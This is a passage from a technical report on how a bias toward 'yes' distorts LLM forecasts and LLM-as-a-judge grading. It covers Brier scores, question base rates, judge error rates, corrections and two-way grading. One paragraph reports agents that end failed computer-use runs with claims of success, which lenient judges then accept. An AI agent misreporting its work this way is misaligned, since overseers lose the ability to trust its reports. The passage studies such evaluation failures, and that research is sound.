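GPT-5.4-mini's excess in OptimismBench was about 13 percentage points, or 6.5 points per answer if the bias was equally strong in both wordings. A bias of that size adds 0.065² = 0.0042 to the Brier score. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* (October 2025) found that models' Brier scores on ForecastBench, the institute's benchmark, were improving by about 0.016 a year. At that rate, removing the bias would improve the score by about as much as three months of progress. The best model at the time scored 0.101 and superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records, scored 0.081, so 0.0042 is about a fifth of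 that gap.

An uneven bias adds more error than a uniform one with the same average. If a model overestimates the probability of half the events by 13 points and has no bias on the rest, its average bias is 6.5 points, but it adds 0.0085 to the mean squared error, twice as much as a uniform 6.5-point bias.

The formula also assumes that the forecaster would be right on average without the lean. If its average error without the lean is e, a constant lean of b changes the expected score by b² + 2be. For a forecaster that is 5 points too low on average, a lean of 6.5 points changes the score by 0.0042 − 0.0065 = −0.0023, which is an improvement.

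### Thresholds, rare events and trades

Suppose a warehouse owner can spend $15,000 on barriers that would prevent $100,000 of flood damage. The barriers are worth buying if the chance of a flood is above 15%. The true chance is 10%, but the model's estimate is 16.5%, so the owner pays $15,000 to avoid an expected loss of $10,000. The bias costs the owner an expected $5,000, or 5 cents per dollar at risk.

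The Brier score makes this look negligible because it averages over users with every possible threshold. A lean of b misleads only users whose threshold is between t and t + b, who lose an average of b/2 per dollar at risk. If thresholds were spread evenly from 0 to 1, the average loss over all users would be b²/2, or 0.2 cents per dollar. An owner who repeatedly faces decisions close to the same threshold can lose more than twenty times as much.

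For rare events, the harm depends on how large the bias is at probabilities near zero. A constant bias of 6.5 points would turn a 1% risk into 7.5%. This would raise the expected Brier score by only 0.0042, but a safety team would prepare for a risk more than seven times the real one. If the bias is constant in log-odds and equals 6.5 points at even odds, the 1% becomes 1.3%. The smaller error is more plausible because the excess usually shrinks towards the extremes, as Jev's did.

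The bias does more harm in trading, where it can make a losing purchase look profitable. A contract on a prediction market pays $1 if the event happens. Suppose the true chance is 10%, the forecast is 16.5% and the contract costs 12 cents. A trader who trusts the forecast expects to gain 4.5 cents and buys, but loses 2 cents on average because the contract's average payout is 10 cents. If the bias is instead a shift in log-odds that turns 10% into 12.6%, the trader still buys, because the forecast is still above the price.

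If the trader also asks the model whether the event will *not* happen, the constant lean gives 96.5%. A contract on that outcome costs 88 cents, so it appears to offer 8.5 cents of profit. The two contracts together cost $1 and pay exactly $1, yet the forecasts imply a total gain of 13 cents, because they add up to 113%. Before every bet, a trading system can check whether both sides of the market look underpriced, which would mean that at least one forecast is wrong.

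Traders also bet only where their forecast differs from the price. The price is usually the better estimate, so these bets tend to select for the forecaster's mistakes. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) examined the 527 forecasters that ForecastBench had tested by August 2026. On market questions, 442 of them scored worse than the market price the benchmark supplied, and none beat it after a correction for the number of tests.

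### How the question set hides or flatters a lean

Questions on forecasting platforms mostly resolve no. In the spring 2026 tournament for AI forecasters on Metaculus, 67% of the yes/no questions resolved no, close to the rate of about 70% on the site's main feed. Lu and Zhang (2026), in *The Corroboration Illusion*, sampled 500 questions that ForecastBench had taken from four platforms, and 15% resolved yes. One reason is that platforms can have a question for every entrant in a contest that only one can win. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, give the example of a conclave with 100 cardinals, where 99 questions resolve no if a platform has one for each cardinal.

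Questions written from news reports, by contrast, lean toward yes. Paleka, Goel and colleagues quote one from such a dataset that asks whether somebody would find a body in a trash can on a particular block of a Detroit street in early November 2024. It resolved yes, and nobody would have thought to ask it beforehand. They also trained a small language model from 2021 on similar questions, balanced between yes and no. It answered more than 80% of new questions correctly without any news, so it must have been inferring answers from the wording.

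Choosing only questions that have already resolved can also raise the share of yes answers in a question set. "Will Sudan experience a civil war before 2036?" can resolve early only if the answer is yes. Paleka, Goel and colleagues found that such early resolutions made up at least 3.8% of one well-known dataset.

Because of the term 2be, the choice of questions can multiply the lean's apparent harm or turn it into a benefit. For a forecaster who is otherwise right on average, a lean of 6.5 points toward yes worsens the score by 0.004. Suppose instead that a forecaster's probabilities would average 30% without the lean. On news-based questions, of which 45% resolve yes, the same lean *improves* the score by 0.015. On platform questions, of which 15% resolve yes, it worsens the score by 0.024.

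Brier scores from different question sets are also hard to compare, because the score for always answering the base rate depends on that rate. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nel, 2025) introduces KalshiBench, built from questions on the US exchange Kalshi. The set is unusually balanced, with 42% yes and 58% no.

| Question set | Share resolving yes | Brier score for always answering that share |
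|---|---|---|
| Lu and Zhang's 500 platform questions | 15% | 0.127 |
| Metaculus tournament, spring 2026 | 33% | 0.221 |
| KalshiBench, the 300 questions Nel tested | 40% | 0.240 |
| KalshiBench, all 1,531 questions | 42% | 0.244 |

Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0.227 on KalshiBench, slightly better than that simple strategy. Lu and Zhang's best forecaster scored 0.159 on their questions, which is worse than the simple strategy on those questions, though it looks better than Claude's score. Answering 0 to every question would have scored 0.150, better than any of their forecasters. Low forecasts score well on a set like this, which is why Pratt and colleagues were suspicious of PaLM 2's good score.

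A question set with a fairly even split of yes and no outcomes can still have uneven splits within topics. In Nel's sample, 60% of the questions about companies resolved yes, compared with 21% of those about elections.

A tester can remove the imbalance by reversing a random half of the questions. For each event, a coin toss decides whether the model sees the original question or its exact opposite. About half of the questions then resolve yes, whatever the original base rate. If the model is otherwise coherent, an error of e on the original wording becomes −e on the reversed wording, so the 2be terms cancel on average and a lean costs its true b². The average forecast also becomes informative:

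mean forecast − 0.5 ≈ half the mean excess

With 6.5 points of affirmation bias in each wording, the average forecast would be about 56.5%. Estimating the bias this way requires only one question per event, although asking both wordings gives a more precise result.

Evaluators should also report the Brier score separately for events that happened and events that didn't, alongside those of a reference such as the market price. Raising a 30% forecast by 6.5 points lowers the squared error from 0.49 to 0.40 if the event happens and raises it from 0.09 to 0.13 if it doesn't. A model that scores better than the reference on events that happened and worse on events that didn't is therefore giving higher forecasts than the reference. An equally weighted average of the two scores, like the one Pratt and colleagues used, would hide this pattern.

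### Two ways to misread a calibration table

Cho and Koshiyama point out that calibration error, the average gap between forecasts and the share of events that happen, can't reveal a lean toward yes or no because it counts errors in both directions as positive. In Nel's results, for example, Claude Opus 4.5 had a calibration error of 0.120. Its forecasts below 10% averaged 5%, but 19% of those events happened. Its forecasts above 90% averaged 95%, but only 70% of those events happened. Low forecasts were too low and high ones too high, which is overconfidence rather than a lean.

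The forecasts in the table average 44%, while 40% of the questions resolved yes. This 4-point lean toward yes could be chance, because the standard error is nearly 3 points.

GPT-5.2's probabilities in the same test averaged 80%, which would be a far larger lean, at 40 points, but many of them were probably not forecasts of "yes". Nel asked for a yes/no answer and then for the confidence, from 0 to 100, that the answer was "yes". GPT-5.2 gave a number below 50 only once in 300 questions. If all the other numbers had meant "probably yes", it would have been right about 40% of the time, but its yes/no answers were right 65% of the time. It must often have answered "no" and then given its confidence in that "no". DeepSeek-V3.2's numbers follow a similar pattern. The mix-up probably explains much of GPT-5.2's poor Brier score of 0.433, and it weakens Nel's conclusion that longer reasoning harmed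 the model's calibration.

A tester should check that a "no" answer usually comes with a probability below 50% before averaging anything.

### Does retrieved news raise the forecast?

Most AI forecasters search for news before they answer. Lu and Zhang mainly studied how false articles could mislead such systems, but they also tested their forecasters with and without retrieval of genuine news. The forecasters used two small open models, Qwen2.5-7B and Hermes-3-8B, and had to list at least three reasons for "no" and three for "yes" before giving a probability.

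Even without news, both models' average forecasts were far above 15%, the share of events that happened, and adding news raised them further. The table shows how much of each Brier score comes from the average error.

| Model | News | Mean forecast | Brier score | From the average error | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | No | 0.33 | 0.159 | 0.032 | 0.127 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Yes | 0.49 | 0.250 | 0.116 | 0.134 |
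| Hermes-3-8B | No | 0.42 | 0.192 | 0.073 | 0.119 |
| Hermes-3-8B | Yes | 0.48 | 0.226 | 0.109 | 0.117 |

News made both models' scores worse, almost entirely because it raised their average forecast. The articles did contain useful information, since both models became slightly better at ranking events that happened above events that didn't. Qwen's average forecast with news was still 0.39 even with a warning in the prompt that most such questions resolve no and that news coverage of a possibility isn't evidence for it.

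The search results could also explain this, without any affirmation bias. A search for "Will China unban Bitcoin?" finds articles about a possible unbanning, and a model that treats coverage as evidence will raise its estimate. Lu and Zhang asked each question in only one direction, so they didn't test whether the model would lower its answer to the opposite question to match. Asking both questions, with and without search, would test this if the model ran a separate search for each question, as it would in normal use.

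Evidence from larger models is mixed and doesn't include their average forecast. Karkar and Chopra (2026), in *Future Is Unevenly Distributed*, gave four models 150 questions, first alone and then with up to ten news snippets each. Averaged over the six topics, GPT-5's accuracy rose from 63% to 66%, while the accuracy of GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet fell by 2 to 4 percentage points. All four changes are small enough that they could be due to chance.

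In two of their examples, a model changed a correct "no" to a wrong "yes" after reading news. One question was whether US tariffs on China would exceed 150% by the end of June 2025, and the model had read headlines suggesting that such a rise was likely. The other was about the S&P 500 share index, and the model had read about record highs. In a third example, a model changed a correct "yes" to a wrong "no" after reading news, because it mistook the MATS academic programme for a trucking show with the same initials. These three examples were chosen to illustrate different mistakes, so they can't show whether news generally pushes models towards "yes".

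### Averaging models keeps a lean they share

Forecasting systems often average the forecasts of several models, which reduces errors that differ between models but not a bias they share. The bias of the average forecast is the average of the models' biases, however many models there are. If two models overestimate an event's probability by 10 and 2 points and a third underestimates it by 12, their average is exactly right. If all three overestimate it, by 12, 7 and 14 points, their average is 11 points too high.

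The second set of numbers is close to what *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) found for three older models on 568 resolved Metaculus questions. The models had no search tool and replied with only a number. On average, their forecasts were too high by 0.118 for GPT-4o, 0.071 for Claude Sonnet and 0.140 for Gemini 1.5 Pro. Averaging the three models' forecasts would leave an upward bias of 0.11, which accounts for 0.012 of the Brier score.

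The lean was probably larger on questions the models had to forecast. All three models gave the correct answer to 27% of the questions with near certainty, so Spiro flagged those as questions whose outcomes the models may have seen in training. They add almost nothing to the average error, so the lean on the other questions must have been roughly 0.15.

Spiro puts more weight on another result, that the models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77. From this, he concludes that three models are worth about 1.3 independent ones. The usual formula for k models with correlation ρ gives

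k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ) = 3 / 2.54 ≈ 1.2

However, the correlation is weaker evidence of shared mistakes than it appears, because each error is the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for every model. Suppose 40% of questions resolve yes, and two forecasters who know nothing about them each answer 40% plus independent random noise of about 10 points. Their errors will have a correlation of 0.96, although their forecasts have only the average in common. Correlation also ignores any constant lean, because the calculation first subtracts each model's average error. Those averages show that all three models leaned the same way.

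These results don't show why the models' forecasts were too high, because Spiro asked each question in only one direction and human forecasters made some of the same errors. The Metaculus community's forecasts were too high by 0.250 on technology questions that resolved before November 2022, and the three models' forecasts were too high by 0.249 on the wider set of technology questions. The human figure comes from only 16 questions, but it suggests that part of the models' lean came from misjudging these events rather than from how the questions were phrased.

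OptimismBench allows a more direct calculation because it contains both wordings. Averaging the forecasts of all sixteen models would give an excess of about 7.5 points, since fourteen of them have excesses of the same sign. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 have excesses of opposite signs, and averaging only these two would leave an excess of about 1 point. A system builder who wants averaging to reduce affirmation bias therefore needs to combine models whose excesses have opposite signs on the kind of question the system will face.

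### Where AI forecasters stand in 2026

The best AI forecasters are now about as accurate as the best people. In Metaculus's FutureEval tournaments, a team of the ten best AI systems, or bots, competes with ten professional forecasters. The bots' head-to-head score on each question is 100 × ln(bots' probability / professionals' probability), using the probability each team gave to the actual outcome. Zero means equal accuracy. The bots averaged −20.03 in the second quarter of 2025 and −1.25 in spring 2026. In summer 2026 they averaged −0.26, a difference from zero that could easily be due to chance (Wilson, 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*). Four of the professionals still outscored every individual bot. A team of all 274 bots did worse than the top ten, scoring −12.08.

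Results on ForecastBench are similar. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. One system, from Cassi AI, ranked above the superforecasters on questions from prediction platforms. The institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so the comparison relies on statistical extrapolation. In November, Alexander (2026) wrote in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI forecasters equal or beat top human performance on traditional questions, with general-purpose models about six months behind the specialised systems.

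None of these analyses reports whether the bots' forecasts on yes/no questions were too high or too low, and high accuracy doesn't rule out a bias. If the bots matched the professionals except for a constant bias of 6.5 percentage points towards "yes", their score would drop by an average of about 0.9 points on events with a 50% chance and 1.7 points on events with a 10% chance. Their average score on the 63 yes/no questions in spring was −2.51, which is low enough to be consistent with a bias of that size, but also with a bias towards "no" or no bias at all.

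A bot's prompt may also change the direction of the bias. Metaculus runs its own bots with a prompt that instructs the model to state the status quo and to describe a "no" scenario before a "yes" scenario. It also includes the advice that good forecasters give the status quo extra weight. Because most questions on the platform resolve no, these instructions could offset a lean towards "yes" or even reverse it. A tournament result therefore measures a model together with its prompt and search tools, and may not predict well how the same model would answer in an ordinary chat.

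Metaculus could find out whether the bots' forecasts were higher or lower than the professionals' by splitting the head-to-head scores by outcome. If the professionals forecast 10% and the bots forecast 16.5%, the bots gain 50 points when the event happens and lose 7.5 when it doesn't. Across a season, bots that gave higher forecasts than the professionals would gain points on questions that resolved yes and lose points on those that resolved no. Metaculus would also have to ask some of the bots whether each event will not happen to find out whether the way the question was asked caused the difference.

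## What the bias does to model-graded evaluations

Developers often have one language model grade another's answers, because people are slower and cost more. As with forecasting questions, the effect of a bias towards "yes" depends on how the question is worded. The bias inflates the pass rate if the grader is asked "Is the answer correct?" and the error rate if it is asked "Does the answer contain an error?"

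The wording of the question matters most when the event being counted is rare. Suppose an AI agent deletes files it should have kept in 1% of its runs. The model that reviews the runs wrongly answers "yes" 5% of the time when the correct answer is no, and wrongly answers "no" 1% of the time when the correct answer is yes. It reports incidents in 5.9% of runs when asked "Did the agent delete files it should have kept?", but in only 1.9% when asked "Did the agent keep every file it should have kept?"

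### From the judge's errors to the pass rate

Let r be the true share of good answers. The judge's sensitivity, S, is the share of good answers it passes, and its specificity, C, is the share of bad answers it fails. The observed pass rate is

P = rS + (1 − r)(1 − C)

Take a judge with S = 0.95 and C = 0.60. A model with 70% good answers gets a pass rate of 0.665 + 0.120 = 78.5%, and a model with 60% gets 0.570 + 0.160 = 73%. Both look better than they are, and the gap between them shrinks from 10 points to 5.5. The same formula, rearranged, shows why:

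P = (1 − C) + rJ, where J = S + C − 1

The measured difference between any two models is the true difference multiplied by J, known as Youden's index. J is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to quality.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that a lenient judge's raw pass rate is too high for weak models and too low for very strong ones. The judge's errors cancel out when the true pass rate is r = (1 − C)/(2 − S − C), which is 89% for the judge above. At higher rates, the good answers it fails outnumber the bad answers it passes.

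### How agreeable judges are

In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) had 14 models write feedback on 366 faulty Python programs by school students. The same models then judged whether each piece of feedback was valid, and human experts labelled the feedback from six of them. Most judges accepted more than 96% of the valid feedback, but they typically rejected less than 25% of the invalid feedback.

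This weakness barely shows in overall accuracy because only about 7.5% of the feedback was invalid. A judge with S = 0.96 and C = 0.25 is 91% accurate, and one that accepted everything would be right 92.5% of the time. The weakness distorts comparisons between models more. The experts found 95.4% of Claude Opus 3's feedback valid and 86.5% of GPT-4's, but this judge would accept 95.0% and 93.2%, respectively.

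Pooling the judges helped only a little. A majority vote of all 14 judges rejected 19.2% of the invalid feedback. When any four judges could veto a piece of feedback, the share rejected rose to 30.9%, and the group still accepted 95.5% of the valid feedback.

S and C each depend on both how well a judge tells good answers from bad and how often it passes an answer when it can't tell. *Judging the Judges* (2024) separates the two with a simple model. The judge applies the criteria correctly to some share of the answers and ignores them on the rest, passing each of those with a fixed probability. It follows that the share judged correctly by the criteria equals J, and the fixed probability equals (1 − C)/(1 − J), the same as the crossover point above.

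| Judge | S | C | J | Passes when it can't tell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical judge of programming feedback | 0.96 | 0.25 | 0.21 | 95% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro on the same feedback | 0.84 | 0.54 | 0.37 | 74% |
| Judge of legal answers | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.82 | 18% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted less of the valid feedback than any of the other 13 judges, but its verdicts were more informative than a typical judge's because it rejected far more of the invalid feedback. The last row comes from *Beyond Case Law* (2026), in which a model graded GPT-4o's answers to legal questions. The grading model was stricter than the human raters and failed answers that were consistent with the facts but not specific enough. Agreeableness is therefore common among judges but not universal. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) suggests one reason for the difference. Judges without a reference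 answer tend to give wrong answers too much credit, while judges that rely only on a reference mark down correct answers that the reference omits.

A judge can also be lenient because of the evidence it is given. *OSReward* (2026) tested judges that decide whether an agent has completed a task on a computer. The judges wrongly accepted three failed runs for every successful run they wrongly rejected, and the ratio was still about two to one for the strongest judges. Their verdicts depended far more on the agent's account of what it did than on the screenshots, so they often passed failed runs that ended with a claim of success.

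### Lenient, or leaning towards "yes"?

None of these figures establishes affirmation bias. A judge that overlooks a bug will approve the feedback whichever way the question runs, and Jain and colleagues' judges chose between labels such as "valid" and "invalid", not between "yes" and "no". The tester has to ask the opposite question as well. Let S₁ and C₁ be the judge's rates for "Is the answer correct?", and S₂ and C₂ its rates for the exact opposite, where "no" counts as a pass. The mean excess in one-word answers is

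E = r(S₁ − S₂) + (1 − r)(C₂ − C₁)

A judge that is merely lenient has the same rates under both wordings, so its excess is zero. Affirmation bias raises S₁ and C₂ and lowers C₁ and S₂. Suppose the judge with S₁ = 0.95 and C₁ = 0.60 has S₂ = 0.80 and C₂ = 0.85. If 70% of the answers are good, the judge passes 78.5% of all answers under the first wording and 60.5% under the second, an excess of 0.18. The tester can measure this excess without human labels.

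Other well-known faults of model judges also cancel out of the excess. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) lists preferences for longer answers, for the judge's own outputs and for answers in a particular position. A judge that favors long answers will say "yes" when asked whether a long answer is correct and "no" when asked whether it is incorrect. To detect that preference, the tester has to lengthen an answer without improving it. The tester can detect a position preference by swapping the order of two answers, and self-preference by comparing the judge's errors on its own answers with those on other models' answers.

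Few studies have directly tested how far a judge's paired probabilities sum above 1. Li and colleagues cite an audit of Jev on 48 judging examples, in which the sums differed from 1 by 0.045. That is somewhat less than the 0.064 they themselves measured on text labels, but the audit's figure doesn't show whether the sums were above or below 1.

Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, reversed the grading criteria for answers to health questions and left the answers unchanged. The judge, Qwen2.5-7B, should have reversed its verdict every time, but it did so for 16.8% of the answers written by one model and 32.2% of those written by another. The judge could still lean strongly in either direction, because an unchanged verdict may mean that it found both criteria met or neither. For the first model's answers, where 83.2% of the verdicts were unchanged, the mean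 excess could be anywhere from −0.83 to +0.83. Some reversed criteria may not have been exact opposites of the originals, and the judge is a small model from 2024. It also often missed changes in the answers, changing its verdict in only 37.7% of pairs when a bad answer replaced a good one under the same criterion.

Newer judges follow the content of a rule much better. In *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026), replacing a strict safety policy with a lenient one changed 32% to 71% of verdicts, almost all of them from unsafe to safe. Moving an exception to a different place in the policy changed 6% to 9% of verdicts, though it should have changed none.

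In *Same Rule, Different Verdicts*, Han and Kim (2026) tested a different kind of negation. They wrote criteria for counselling conversations in two forms with the same meaning, for example that the counsellor ends with a summary and that the counsellor does not end without one. Six inexpensive models gave the two forms different verdicts in 12.1% of cases with English criteria and 14.1% with Korean ones. In one case, Claude Haiku 4.5 explained that the counsellor had given a summary but then ruled that the counsellor had violated the criterion, so a person who read only the explanation would have missed the error.

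Those changes in verdict don't measure affirmation bias. Good conduct meets both forms of the criterion, so a judge that leans towards "met" would lean that way on both and look consistent. The result is a reason to state criteria affirmatively. Claude Opus 5.5, which reasoned before answering, also judged a set of short Korean conversations written for the test. It never changed its verdict when the criteria were in English, and changed it in 3.5% of cases when they were in Korean.

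### Scores depend on the scale

Many judges give a score instead of a verdict, and they could favour one end of the scale. *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* (2026) reversed the numbers on grading scales but kept the description of each level. In 34 of 35 combinations of judge and benchmark, the reversed scores, once converted back, agreed with the original scores less than two runs on the original scale agreed with each other. The judges were therefore responding to the numbers as well as the descriptions, although a drop in agreement doesn't show whether they favoured high numbers.

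The number of levels in the rating format also affects the ratings. In *Presentation Sensitivity in Typed Decision Models for Subjective Text Evaluation* (2026), a seven-level format lowered Jev's ratings of humour by 7.6 percentage points, while a three-level format raised its ratings of relevance by 5.9. Shifts this large can change how many answers reach a fixed pass mark, even if the ranking of the answers stays much the same.

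The source of an answer seems to matter less for stated confidence. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* gave models their own earlier answers and asked only for the probability that each was right. The stated probability differed from the original by at most 0.022.

### Correcting the pass rate with human labels

Solving the pass-rate formula for r gives a correction:

r = (P + C − 1) / (S + C − 1)

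For the first example, this turns 78.5% back into 70% and 73% back into 60%. The tester estimates S and C by having people label a sample of answers that the judge has also graded.

The correction divides by J, so it magnifies any error in P, S or C when J is small. If the judge grades n answers and people label a separate sample of g good and b bad ones, the standard error is approximately

(1/J) √( P(1 − P)/n + r²S(1 − S)/g + (1 − r)²C(1 − C)/b )

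Suppose the judge grades 1,000 answers and people label 200, of which 140 are good and 60 bad. If the judge accepts 95% of good answers (S = 0.95) and rejects 60% of bad ones (C = 0.60), the 95% interval for the corrected share of good answers is about ±9 points. If C is only 0.15, J = S + C − 1 falls from 0.55 to 0.10 and the interval widens to about ±41 points, too wide to be useful. Having the judge grade more answers hardly helps, because most of the uncertainty comes from the labelled sample.

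Human labels alone may give a more precise estimate than the corrected one. In this example, the average of 200 labels has an interval of about ±6 points, which is narrower than the corrected estimate's. Lee and colleagues derived a condition for when the correction is worth using. A judge that is equally accurate on good and bad answers must be more than 85% accurate, even in the most favourable case, where half the answers are good and the judge grades an unlimited number. None of the seven judges they examined on Chatbot Arena, where people vote between two chatbots' replies, met the condition. GPT-4.1-mini met it on another benchmark, AlpacaEval.

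A more serious danger is using S and C measured on one model's answers to correct the results for another's. Lee and colleagues show that the correction still works if the two sets of answers have different shares of good answers, provided S and C stay the same. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found that S and C can differ greatly between models. When Mistral Large judged answers to biology questions, its J was 0.09 for answers from Gemma 3 12B and 0.38 for answers from Qwen 2.5 7B.

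| Estimate | Gemma's accuracy minus Qwen's, in points |
|---|---|
| True difference | +4.8 |
| Raw pass rates | −12.7 |
| Corrected with one S and C for both models | −33.0 |
| Human labels for each model, refined by the judge | +14.9 |

The shared correction ranked the models in the wrong order, and its 95% interval, from −49 to −19, excluded zero. The last row uses PPI++, which starts from the average of the human labels for each model and relies on the judge less when J is low. It ranked the models correctly, but its interval also excluded the true difference. Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model, with an interval, and making weaker claims when J is low or differs between models.

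Jain and colleagues' correction also assumes that S and C are the same for every model. They fitted the judges' error rates to all 14 models' feedback at once, using human labels for five of the models. The correction's largest error was 1.2 percentage points, compared with 2.8 for the four-judge veto. The assumption evidently held well enough for their programming feedback, but it would have failed on Fiedler's biology questions.

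### When a model decides what happened

Some forecasting benchmarks use language models to decide how their questions resolved. If the resolver is biased towards "yes", the recorded outcomes will be too. Suppose 30% of the events happened, and the resolver records "yes" for 99% of those and 7% of the others. The recorded base rate is then 34.6%. A forecaster whose probabilities average 30% would appear to underestimate by 4.6 points, and one whose probabilities average 34.6% would appear unbiased. If the same model makes the forecasts and resolves the questions, its bias in resolving them could hide some of its bias in forecasting.

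Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, resolved 1,499 questions with three Gemini 3 Pro agents, and added Claude Opus 4.5 when the three disagreed. An expert checked 100 of the results and found one false "yes", one false "no" and two questions that should have been void. These errors show no bias towards "yes" or "no", but 100 questions are too few to rule one out. If the correct answer to about 70 of them was "no", the same proportion as in the full set, one false "yes" is compatible with a false-yes rate of nearly 8%. The clearer fault was that the system declared questions void too rarely, and the Gemini agents alone would never have done so.

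Discarding doubtful cases can also introduce bias. Paleka and colleagues dropped news-based questions when a model's resolution differed from the one in the source article. If the model's mistakes are mostly false "yes" answers, this filter removes mostly "no" questions and raises the share of "yes" answers among the rest. The effect was probably small, since they put the model's accuracy above 95%.

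Prediction markets offer larger tests, and real money depends on their resolutions. In *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution*, Kota (2026) gave three models the same search results for 1,189 questions from the exchange Kalshi. Each model was right about 82% of the time, and a confidence-weighted vote was right 83.4% of the time. In *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?*, Wen, Zhou and Huang (2026) compared five models with the final resolutions of 259 disputed questions on the market Polymarket, and agreement ranged from 71% to 90%. Neither study reports whether the models erred more often towards "yes" or "no". This matters because a resolver that is wrong on 18% of questions would move the recorded base rate by 18 percentage points if all its mistakes went the same way.

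### Grading both ways

A tester can guard against a lean in either direction by grading each answer twice:

1. Write the criterion affirmatively, then write its exact opposite. "Does the answer contain an error?" is not the opposite of "Is the answer correct?" if an incomplete answer counts as incorrect. "Is it true that the answer meets the criterion?" and "Is it true that the answer does not meet the criterion?" are safer.
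2. Ask the two questions in separate conversations, with the same reference answer and the same instructions about reasoning.
3. Record a pass or a fail only if the two verdicts agree. Send every other answer to a person, including those where the judge is unsure.
4. Hide the judge's verdicts from that person, and mix in a random sample of answers on which the verdicts agreed.
5. Report how many answers got "yes" to both questions and how many got "no" to both, as well as the final pass rate.

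Take 1,000 answers, 700 of them good, and the judge with S₁ = 0.95, C₁ = 0.60, S₂ = 0.80 and C₂ = 0.85. If its errors under the two wordings are independent, the results are:

| | Passes both ways | Fails both ways | Goes to a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 700 good answers | 532 | 7 | 161 |
| 300 bad answers | 18 | 153 | 129 |

If the human graders make no mistakes, the final pass rate is (532 + 18 + 161)/1,000 = 71.1%, close to the true 70%. For a model with 60% good answers, the final pass rate is 61.8%, so the gap between the two models is 9.3 points, compared with 5.5 from the first wording alone. This method requires people to grade 29% of the answers.

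The tester can't avoid that work by dropping the answers with conflicting verdicts. Of the 710 answers with matching verdicts, 550 pass, and that 77.5% pass rate is almost as inflated as the one-way result. Counting unsure verdicts as passes or fails is also risky. *AgentJudgeBench* (2026) converted a three-level scale that allowed half marks to two levels, and the new ranking of the judges had almost no correlation with the old one.

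Assuming that the verdicts are independent is also optimistic. A judge that doesn't notice an error will pass the answer both ways, so agreement between its two verdicts doesn't protect against ordinary leniency. Different models also share mistakes. In Kota's test, Llama-3.3-70B was wrong on 77% of the questions that DeepSeek-V3 got wrong. Agreement was still a useful filter. When all three models agreed with high confidence, they were right 97.9% of the time, and accepting those answers would have left 53% of the questions for people to judge.

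The random sample in step 4 shows how many errors the filter misses. If people reject 5 of 100 answers that passed both ways, about 5% of the automatic passes are wrong, and the tester can reduce the number of automatic passes by 5% before reporting the pass rate.

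## Correcting the bias

The simplest correction for affirmation bias is to ask the model every time both whether the event will happen and whether it won't, then combine the answers. The purchasing manager's two answers imply a 0.65 and a 0.50 chance of delivery, which average 0.575. The chance of a missed delivery is then 0.425, above the company's threshold of 0.40, so the company orders the parts whichever question the manager asks first.

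The wording no longer determines the decision. Whether the decision is any better depends on what caused the error.

### What the average removes

In the earlier additive model, with true probability t, affirmation bias a and valence tilt v, the original question gives p = t + a + v and the opposite implies 1 − q = t − a + v. Averaging the two estimates gives

(p + 1 − q)/2 = t + v

Averaging the estimates from the two wordings cancels the affirmation bias exactly, whatever its size or sign. It doesn't remove the valence tilt or any mistake about the event itself. For example, if the model doesn't know that the supplier's factory has burned down, it will overestimate the chance of delivery in both wordings, so the average will also be too high.

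Averaging a model's probability for a label with one minus its probability for the negation leaves a bias of (a₁ − a₂)/2, where a₁ is the bias when asking about the label and a₂ is the bias when asking about the negation. Jev's errors are 0.047 on single labels and 0.007 on their negations, so averaging would leave its estimates for single labels 0.020 too high. That error is smaller than from asking about the label alone but larger than from asking only the negated question.

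If the model overlooks "not", it gives an event and its negation the same probability p, so averaging yields (p + 1 − p)/2, which is 0.5 for every event. A good forecast of 0.9 then becomes a useless 0.5. A tester should rule out this fault before averaging.

### Three ways to combine two answers

Instead of averaging probabilities, a tester can rescale the two answers so they sum to one, or average in log-odds. The table applies each method to the two pairs used earlier to explain the arbitrage measure.

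| Method | Formula | 0.62 and 0.48 | 0.04 and 0.99 | Bias it removes exactly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | (p + 1 − q)/2 | 0.570 | 0.025 | The same amount added to both answers |
| Rescaling | p/(p + q) | 0.564 | 0.039 | Both answers too high by the same factor |
| Log-odds average | Mean of the log-odds of p and 1 − q, turned back into a probability | 0.571 | 0.020 | The same amount added to the log-odds of both answers |

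The choice of method hardly matters when the odds are near even. For the rare event, rescaling gives almost twice the probability that the log-odds average does. Dividing 0.04 by 1.03 barely lowers it, even though the model's answer to the opposite question implied a probability of only 0.01. Rescaling also corrects a constant bias poorly. If a model adds 0.08 to both answers about an event with a 10% chance, rescaling gives 0.18/1.16 = 0.155, while the plain average gives the correct 0.10.

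The log-odds average suits a bias that gets smaller as the probability nears 0 or 1. It also works if the model gives too little weight to the outcome that the question doesn't mention. In the earlier example of this, where the model answers 0.122 and 0.918 and the true probability is 0.10, the log-odds average gives 0.100, the plain average gives 0.102 and rescaling gives 0.117.

A weakness of averaging in log-odds is that an answer of exactly 0 or 1 overrides the other answer. If a model gives a probability of 0 for an event and 0.60 for its opposite, the averaged probability is 0, even though the second answer implies a 40% chance. Limiting all answers to between 0.01 and 0.99 before averaging, as Li and colleagues did, raises the result to 0.076.

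### The price that leaves no sure profit

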